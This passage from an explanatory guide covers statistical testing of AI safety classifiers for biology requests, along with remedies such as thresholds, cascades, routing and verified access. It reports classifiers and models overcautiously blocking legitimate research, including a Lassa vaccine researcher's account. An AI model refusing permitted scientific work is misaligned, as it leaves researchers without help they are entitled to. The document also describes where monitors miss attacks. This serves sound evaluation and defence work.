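A proportional sample contains about two research requests, so the measured block rate for researchers could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Because the classifier blocks two in five research requests, there is a 36% chance that it would block neither request in the sample, and the report would then show no problem for researchers.

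Equal allocation fixes this. An approximate 95% interval for a measured rate $p$ from $n$ independent requests is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $n = 667$, the interval is 3.7 percentage points either side of 40%. The hospital may not need that much precision. About 92 research requests would give an interval of 10 points either side, which is enough to show that the classifier is a serious obstacle to the research group.

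Equal allocation creates a new trap, though. A plain average of the three rates is 15%, because the sample contains far more researchers than the hospital does. To estimate the overall rate, each stratum's rate $F_h$ has to count in proportion to its share of allowed requests, $W_h$:

$$F = \sum_h W_h F_h = 0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.019 \times 5\% + 0.001 \times 40\% \approx 0.23\%$$

In real traffic, the share of allowed requests is nearly the same as the share of all requests, as long as violations are rare.

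Neither design measures the overall rate well. Both give an interval of roughly 0.2 percentage points either side of 0.23%, since 667 general requests would contain less than one false positive on average and 1,960 would contain about two. If violations are rare, the tester can improve the estimate for the general stratum by running 100,000 general requests through the classifier and labelling only the hundred or so that it blocks, since every false positive is among them. Together with the 667 requests from each of the other strata, this would narrow the overall interval to about 0.04 points either side. The same method doesn't work for misses, because they are among the requests the classifier lets through.

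The intervals also assume that the requests are independent. Real requests come in clusters, since one laboratory may send hundreds about the same project, and the classifier is likely to treat them alike. If each of $n$ laboratories supplies $k$ requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts from the same laboratory, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

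independent requests. With 667 requests from 20 laboratories and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 160, and the interval around 40% widens from 4 points either side to 8. The remedy is to draw a few requests from many users instead of many from a few.

### Rare hazards and repeated runs

Hazardous requests are much harder to collect, so testers often work with a few dozen. BioSecBench-Refusal has 46 hazardous tasks. If a classifier caught every one of 46 independent hazardous items, its true miss rate $m$ might still be well above zero. The largest rate that would produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time satisfies

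$$(1-m)^{46} = 0.05$$

which gives $m \approx 6.3\%$. A perfect score on 46 items is therefore compatible with missing about one hazardous request in 16. It would take 299 items without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%.

Even that limit holds only for hazards like those in the test, because a group of experts thought up the 46 tasks rather than drawing them at random from dangerous people's requests.

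Running the same items again doesn't solve the problem. Three runs of 46 tasks produce 138 results. Treating those results as independent would lower the limit from 6.3% to 2.1%, even though the test contains no new hazards. If a classifier always labels the same text the same way, the second and third runs add no information. The formula for clustered laboratories also applies to repeated runs, with prompts in place of laboratories and runs in place of requests.

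Weidener and colleagues overstated their sample size for RefusalBench's 15 openly harmful prompts by counting repeated runs as separate trials. They ran each prompt five times and, for the seven models that refused every time, reported an interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate, based on 75 trials. The same method applied to 15 prompts gives 79.6% to 100%. They expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of such prompts, but 15 prompts are too few to establish that any model does. The effective sample may be even smaller, because the team created the prompts by filling in eight templates.

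Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a user whose request is blocked would get an answer by sending it again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes models that split the variation in results into its sources and estimate how difficult each item is. A small buyer can do without these models by averaging the runs for each prompt, then calculating the confidence interval with the number of prompts as the sample size.

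### Matched sets

A stratified sample can show that the classifier blocks research requests more often than general ones, but not why. The researchers' requests differ from those of other staff in subject, vocabulary, attachments and length. To find the cause, a tester can write several versions of the same harmless request that differ in only one respect.

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Base | A short question in everyday words about why a yeast culture is growing slowly |
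| Vocabulary | The same question in a microbiologist's terms |
| Concreteness | The base question, asked about yesterday's batch at a stated temperature |
| Attachment | The base question with a table of growth readings |
| Length | The base question with unrelated harmless notes, as long as the table |

The last version controls for length, since attaching a table also makes the request longer. If requests with the table are blocked and those with the notes aren't, length alone isn't the cause.

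The analysis compares versions of the same request. Say a tester writes 100 such sets, each on a different subject, and the classifier blocks 4 of the base versions and 13 of the vocabulary versions. Ten requests changed from allowed to blocked, and one changed from blocked to allowed. The wording therefore raised the false positive rate by 9 points, with an interval of about 6 points either side. Differences between subjects can't explain the result, because each subject appears in both groups.

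Changing one feature at a time will miss the effects of combinations. A classifier might allow technical terms alone and a table alone, but block the two together. Testing every combination of the four features takes 16 versions of each request instead of five, so it makes sense to combine only the features already suspected of affecting the result.

RefusalBench uses the same idea to vary risk instead of detail, with 47 groups of three prompts, one for each risk tier. Weidener and colleagues checked for other differences between the tiers and found no technical keyword that appeared in only one tier and no statistically significant difference in prompt length. The length test is fairly weak with 47 prompts per tier. It could have missed a difference even if 60% of the prompts in one tier and only 35% in another fell below some length.

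Their published example also shows how hard it is to change just one thing. The benign and dual-use versions name different proteins, as intended, but they also differ in the software they name, the binding strength they request, and whether they request a "protocol" or a "methodology". These differences may even out over 47 groups, but in any single group they could be the reason the verdict changed.

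A matched set also can't estimate the error rate in use. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of plain requests and 10% of those with a table, a set with equal numbers of each gives an average of 6%. At a hospital where only a tenth of requests include a table, the rate would be 2.8%. The set also ignores how features combine in real requests, where people who attach data tend to use technical terms too. Evaluators can use the matched set to find out what to fix and the stratified sample to estimate how many people the problem affects.

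### Checking whether the sample still fits

Users change, so a sample that resembled the hospital's traffic in January may not resemble it in December. Seegmiller and Preum developed LENS, a framework to measure such changes. It uses WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, grouped by time, location, and type of user.

LENS compares two groups of prompts by taking 1,000 from each and calculating several measures of similarity. The most sensitive, MAUVE, clusters the texts by their embeddings and compares how the two groups are spread across the clusters. Lower scores mean a larger shift, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average.

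To test how much the shift mattered, the researchers then trained a small language model on prompts and answers from one group, and a reference model on data that included the test group. Both models answered prompts from the test group, and GPT-4o chose the better answer.

| What differed | Average MAUVE score | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
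| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On average across all three, the mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons. The paper calls this a performance drop, but it doesn't mean that the model's answers were 73% worse.

Prompts differed least between types of user, yet the mismatched models lost about as often in that comparison as in the one between locations. So the size of a measured shift doesn't reliably predict the harm. The study's design may be part of the reason. In the time comparison, both models could learn from the same earlier months, while in the user comparison the reference model learned only from the group being tested. High-volume users also tended to reuse the same template, which could have given the reference model close copies of the test prompts. The location scores may partly reflect language, since one of the published Paris examples is in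 French although the study was meant to cover only English.

LENS measured the quality of a model's answers and didn't test any safety classifier. It also grouped users by when they joined and how often they wrote, not by profession. A hospital therefore can't use the loss rates to estimate how much a shift would raise its false positive rate.

The similarity measures are still useful because they need no labels. A tester can compare the test prompts with this month's requests, and use two random halves of this month's requests as a baseline. The tester has to do this separately for each stratum. Only about one in 1,000 requests from the whole hospital would come from the research group, so that group's work could change completely without affecting a hospital-wide score.

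### Testing again when the safeguards change

Safeguards can change even when the users stay the same. Marshall and colleagues saw large shifts within weeks, so testers should record the date, model name and settings with each result. A sensible routine is to retest after every announced change and at regular intervals, because a provider may adjust a filter without telling its customers.

It's best to keep one fixed set of requests and add a fresh sample for each test. If the results on the fixed set change, the system has probably changed. If only the results on the fresh sample change, a change in the users' work is the more likely reason. With two separate samples of 667 research requests, a difference of less than about 5 percentage points between tests could easily be chance. A tester can usually detect smaller changes by using the same requests both times.

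The set of prompts should be final before the first test. Weidener and colleagues froze theirs in a public repository before running any model, which stops a team from quietly dropping items that give awkward results. But providers receive the prompts during testing, so a fixed set can leak into training. Marshall and colleagues therefore held some prompts back. If a later model does much better on the known prompts than on those held back, the known prompts may have leaked into its training.

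### Keeping hazardous test items safe

A hospital can measure a classifier's false positives with harmless requests alone, but measuring its miss rate requires hazardous ones, and publishing those could help people who intend harm. All three biology teams restrict access to their most dangerous items.

Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their 15 openly harmful prompts but publish the selection criteria, each model's results, and a hash of every prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing a single character of the text changes the code. A researcher who obtains a prompt through an approved channel can use its hash to confirm that it is the one the team tested. The hash doesn't help anyone judge whether the prompt was a fair test, so outsiders still have to trust the labels or find a reviewer with access.

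Results can also be sensitive. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous subject on which most of the 52 models answered every question, and they published the finding without naming the subject. Researchers should take the same care with results from matched sets of hazardous requests, because those results would show which changes let a request through.

Most buyers have no reason to write hazardous prompts themselves. They can ask the provider for miss rates in their field, or ask an evaluator with access to a restricted benchmark to run it on the configuration they plan to buy. Anyone who sends such prompts should get the provider's written permission first, because a misuse monitor may flag the test as an attack and suspend the account. NIST recommends that developers publish a policy protecting good-faith outside researchers from legal action and account restrictions.

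## Choosing a remedy and testing it

Tests can show where a classifier fails, but the right remedy depends on the cause. The table matches five remedies to the causes they suit, though none of the five fixes a gap in the policy.

| Remedy | Cause it suits | Main cost | Result that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The safety margin is wider than the risk justifies | The other error rate rises | A large fall in one error rate and a small rise in the other, within the field concerned |
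| Train on domain data | The classifier misjudges requests on which the policy is clear | Expert labels, and possible loss of older skills | Fewer errors on items from sources that supplied no training data |
| Route to domain-specific classifiers | One model handles several very different kinds of harm badly | More models to maintain, and routing mistakes | Better results than one model trained on the same data |
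| Add a slower reasoning classifier | A cheap classifier flags too many harmless requests | Delay and some recall | Lower false positive rate for the whole system, with an acceptable miss rate |
| Give verified professionals different limits | The text can't show who is asking | Exclusion of some users, and misuse of verified accounts | Fewer blocks for verified users without more misuse |

Only the provider can make most of these changes to a commercial system. A buyer can apply for verified access, adjust a guard model it runs itself, or choose another provider.

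### Moving the threshold

Moving a threshold requires no retraining, but it can't make a classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. As one error rate falls, the other rises by an amount that depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups.

Suppose two classifiers each block 40% of a laboratory's harmless requests, and the provider raises both thresholds until they block 20%. If harmless and dangerous requests have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, the results depend on the gap between the two averages:

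| Gap between average scores | Recall when blocking 40% of harmless requests | Recall when blocking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 77% | 56% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98.5% |

The change makes the better classifier miss almost no additional dangerous requests, while the weaker one lets through another fifth of them. Shieldstral had an AUC of 0.41 on biology requests in LatchBio's small test. If it really ranks them that badly, no threshold would make it useful for biology.

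Providers often fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. OpenAI set the threshold for its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate on general conversations. A wide safety margin like Anthropic's is worthwhile only if it catches harmful requests that a narrower one would miss, and a specialist buyer can ask how much recall the margin adds in its field.

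The way to test a new threshold is to choose it on half of the labelled sample and measure both error rates on the other half. Using the same requests for both steps makes the threshold look slightly better than it is. In one research comparison, Cunningham and colleagues similarly used the test set to choose the weights for combining two classifiers. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

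### Training on domain data

Domain training produces large gains on data like the training data. Adding specialist data to ExpGuard's training raised its F1 on specialist prompts by eight points. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. Training Qwen3Guard-8B on part of GuardZoo raised its accuracy on the rest from 76.1% to 89.0%.

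The gain did not carry over well to new sources. Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets out of training. Their published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the trained Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 84% of unsafe items from familiar sources but no more than about 35% from the two unseen datasets. A hospital that trains a guard model on one laboratory's requests should therefore test it on requests from another.

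Labelling the data takes the most work. Mo and colleagues had three language models label every GuardZoo item and accepted a label only if all three agreed. The models disagreed on 12,327 of the 32,460 items (38%), and people had to label those. Specialist data would probably need more human work, because fewer people are qualified to judge it.

Training can also make the classifier worse at what it already does well. When Mo and colleagues trained single models on one domain after another, the models got worse at identifying the type of violation across the whole benchmark. Mixing older examples into each round of training should reduce the problem, but each update then requires more computation.

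The fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks isn't clear evidence for training, because Anthropic changed the rules as well.

### Routing requests to specialist classifiers

Mo and colleagues also built RouteGuard, which has five small guard models covering agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and picks the relevant models, and the system reports every violation they find. If the router picks no models, the system treats the conversation as safe.

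The fairest comparison is with single guard models trained on the same data. The table uses the best single model on each measure. "Category F1" measures how well a system identified the type of violation in unsafe items.

| | RouteGuard-8B | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| F1, familiar sources | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Category F1, familiar sources | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| F1, unseen sources | 66.3 | 66.1 |
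| Category F1, unseen sources | 53.0 | 46.4 |

Routing gained less than half a point on familiar sources. On unseen sources, it was clearly better at naming the type of violation, but its F1 score for detecting violations was barely higher. RouteGuard's accuracy on unseen sources was also 2.3 points above that of the best single model.

Routing doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar data. Every system that Mo and colleagues tested on the unseen sources did worse there than on the familiar ones. F1 fell partly because unsafe items were rarer in the unseen data. The published scores imply that no more than 24% of the unseen test items were unsafe, compared with at least 58% of the familiar ones. That difference can't explain the fall in category F1, which covers only unsafe items and still dropped by 19 points for RouteGuard.

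The benefit also varied by subject. On agent safety, a small specialist model scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general model of the same size. In cybersecurity the scores were 83.7 and 80.6, and on non-violent misconduct the specialist did slightly worse. The five domains don't include finance, medicine or law, so a bank can't tell from these results whether a separate finance classifier would help.

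Routing may be more useful for maintenance. To add a domain, Mo and colleagues trained one new model and updated the router with a fifth of the data from all domains, leaving the other specialist models unchanged. Overall performance held up better than when they retrained a single model for each new domain. But routing adds another way to miss harm, since a specialist model can't catch a request that the router sends elsewhere. A tester should record where the router sent each request, and include some requests that belong to two fields, such as a fraud question about medical billing.

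### Passing flagged requests to a slower classifier

A second classifier can reconsider what the first one flags. Suppose the first has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the second confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the mistaken ones. The combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. For a million requests, of which 1,000 are disallowed:

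| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed and blocked | 950 | 855 |
| Disallowed and missed | 50 | 145 |
| Allowed but blocked | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 14.6% |

The second stage prevents about 45,000 false positives but lets through 95 more disallowed requests. Raising the first classifier's threshold would also reduce false positives, but it would probably let through more disallowed requests than the second stage does. If scores for harmless and disallowed requests followed normal distributions with equal variance, raising the threshold of a single classifier with 95% recall to cut its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce its recall to about 76%.

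The calculation should use the second classifier's error rates on requests that the first has flagged. Its error rates on a general test set are a valid substitute only if the two classifiers make independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to models from the same family can amount to "one detector with extra latency" because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

The formula in *Agentic Security* (2026) allows for such overlap. If the second classifier repeated the first one's result on half of the mistaken flags and classified the rest independently, it would confirm 55% of all mistaken flags. The combined false positive rate would then be 2.75%, instead of the 0.5% expected if the classifiers were fully independent.

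Using different kinds of classifier can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate guard model were less closely correlated than those of two guard models. Their final system averages the two scores for flagged requests, so the first stage's score still counts. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe paired with a prompted model made fewer errors than either alone.

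Cunningham and colleagues also published refusal rates on production traffic for four systems. These are close to false positive rates. A "high-risk" attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
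| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Replacing the single exchange classifier with a two-stage cascade cut compute by about four-fifths and barely changed the refusal rate. The final system used far less compute than the earlier cascade but refused more traffic. It may also be the most robust, although one successful attack is too little evidence to be sure.

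Anthropic's best-known comparison is between this 0.05% and the 0.38% reported for its 2025 classifiers. *Exstill* (2026) describes the 0.38% as a rise in refusals, not a total. In the newer comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement can't have come from adding a second stage.

The final system's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused roughly one in 110 of those requests. That is encouraging for users in general. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did when all were set to refuse the same share of general conversations. A provider could adopt a cheaper first stage, see no change in its overall refusal rate, and still make the service worse for scientists.

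OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent gives test-set results instead of production false positive rates. The topic classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on data resembling production traffic. Its mistakes mostly cause extra checks. The reasoning monitor, which determines what gets blocked, had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on deliberately hard examples labelled by biology experts, so about 35% of what it flagged should have been allowed.

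Those figures don't determine the false positive rate. With recall $R$, precision $P$ and prevalence $\pi$, it is

$$F = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The monitor's false positive rate would be 46% if half of the examples were disallowed, and 5% if a tenth were. Neither figure would describe ordinary biology traffic, because the examples included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI later used the same two classifiers for GPT-5 without testing them again, although a different main model may produce different answers for them to classify.

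Specialists also bear most of the delay from the second check. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a diabetes researcher complains that Astra pauses for extra thought on every turn. Anyone testing this remedy should therefore record waiting times as well as errors. They should also run the whole system and have experts label some of the requests that the first stage cleared.

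### Giving verified professionals different limits

Verifying users provides information that no classifier can get from the text of a request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that the company calls "more permissive for biology-related work". Researchers apply to join, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Mythos is available only to vetted organisations.

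When it announced free subscriptions for scientists, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give life science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists would stay on Opus-class models for now. In 2025, Anthropic said it vetted exempted users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information.

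OpenAI publishes more of its conditions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations, and the person who submits it must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, clinical work, bioinformatics and supervised teaching. The terms also cover:

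- channels for reporting misconduct
- controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person who oversees use of the programme
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access

Approved users can get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, requires a separate application. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since September.

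The expected-harm rule supports these programmes. In the earlier example, a provider should block a request if more than about one sender in 10,000 would misuse the answer. If one in 5,000 members of the public would misuse it, but only one in 100,000 verified scientists, the provider should block the request from the public and answer the same request from the scientists. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and verification can reduce that friction without changing the limits for anyone else.

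#### Who is left out

Many scientists don't work through an organisation that can apply. In the forum thread, a virologist in Taiwan says they pay for a personal account because their university has no budget for an institutional one. A US doctoral student in immunology, also on a personal account, says they can't use the model for half of their work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an access route for academic labs at US universities, which might help the student but not the virologist.

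After Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria, the federal government called for researchers to develop vaccines. One Lassa vaccine researcher reports asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with computational design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped substantially more, and the researcher used it to finish that stage of the project.

The researcher doesn't mention applying for verified access, so we can't conclude that either company would have refused it. But the restrictions delayed or diverted work on a disease that mainly affects West Africa, and they may have prevented little harm if another system would answer the same questions. The researcher supports biological safeguards but asks that they account for people with few resources who work on endemic diseases.

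The immunology student proposes verifying individuals every year, using a background check, proof of working in the field, publications and a questionnaire. This would reach people the organisational programmes miss. However, the provider could not rely on an employer to supervise the user or report misuse, and the student concedes that background checks would be harder outside the US.

#### What verification proves

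Verification can establish that a person works at a real institution and has a plausible reason to ask, but not what they will do with the answer. The researchers in Anthropic's five disputed cases were working scientists, and some would probably have passed a credential check.

Professionals could also do more harm with an answer than novices could. OpenAI's 2025 threat model included AI help for experts who want to create or modify known biological threats. In the expected-harm rule, verification lowers the probability of misuse but may select people whose misuse would do more harm. This is a good reason to keep the ban on weaponisation help for verified users and to keep monitoring them.

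#### Stolen and misused accounts

An account with looser limits is also more valuable to steal. OpenAI lists account takeover among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and Anthropic has paid outside firms to look for leaked credentials on forums and black markets. OpenAI's 24-hour rule helps only once the customer suspects something, and a lab with a shared password might not notice a stolen account for months.

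Providers can limit the damage by approving named users for particular kinds of work and watching for activity that doesn't fit. A vaccine group that suddenly asks about an unrelated toxin deserves a review, but this check will also produce false positives because researchers change projects.

A provider can test whether verification works by sending the same harmless specialist requests from a verified and an ordinary account. The difference in false positive rates is the benefit to users. Any reduction in safety is much harder to measure, because serious misuse is rare and the provider may never learn of it. Audits of account sharing and drills with simulated stolen credentials would at least test the controls.

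### Running the retest

Whatever the remedy, the retest needs new specialist items and the old general set, with both error rates measured on each. Run the old and new versions on all the items, and write down the acceptable limits before seeing the results. Here is an invented example for a classifier retrained on laboratory requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, new specialist items | 40% | 12% |
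| Miss rate, new specialist items | 20% | 22% |
| False positive rate, old general set | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate, old general set | 10% | 18% |

The last row shows that the retrained classifier misses nearly twice as much harm outside the laboratory as before, perhaps because it lost older skills in training. A provider that published only the first row could still call the retraining a success. The provider could mix general examples back into the training data and test again.

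The specialist items must be new because engineers may have used the old ones to design the fix. Items chosen because the previous version got them wrong are especially misleading, since that version scores zero on them by definition and almost any change will look like an improvement. Such items are still useful for checking that old faults haven't returned, as OpenAI does when it retests models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

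Small changes in the miss rate are hard to confirm. Suppose the old version missed 5 of 46 hazardous items and the new one misses 9, including five that the old version caught, but catches one that the old version missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. The tester should report such a result as inconclusive and obtain more hazardous items from a restricted benchmark before accepting the change.

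A provider can also run the new classifier in "shadow" on live traffic, where it records verdicts without blocking anyone. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month to get their 0.05% figure. Breaking the flags down by field would show whether the new classifier would block specialists more often, and experts could label a sample of the flags before any blocking begins.
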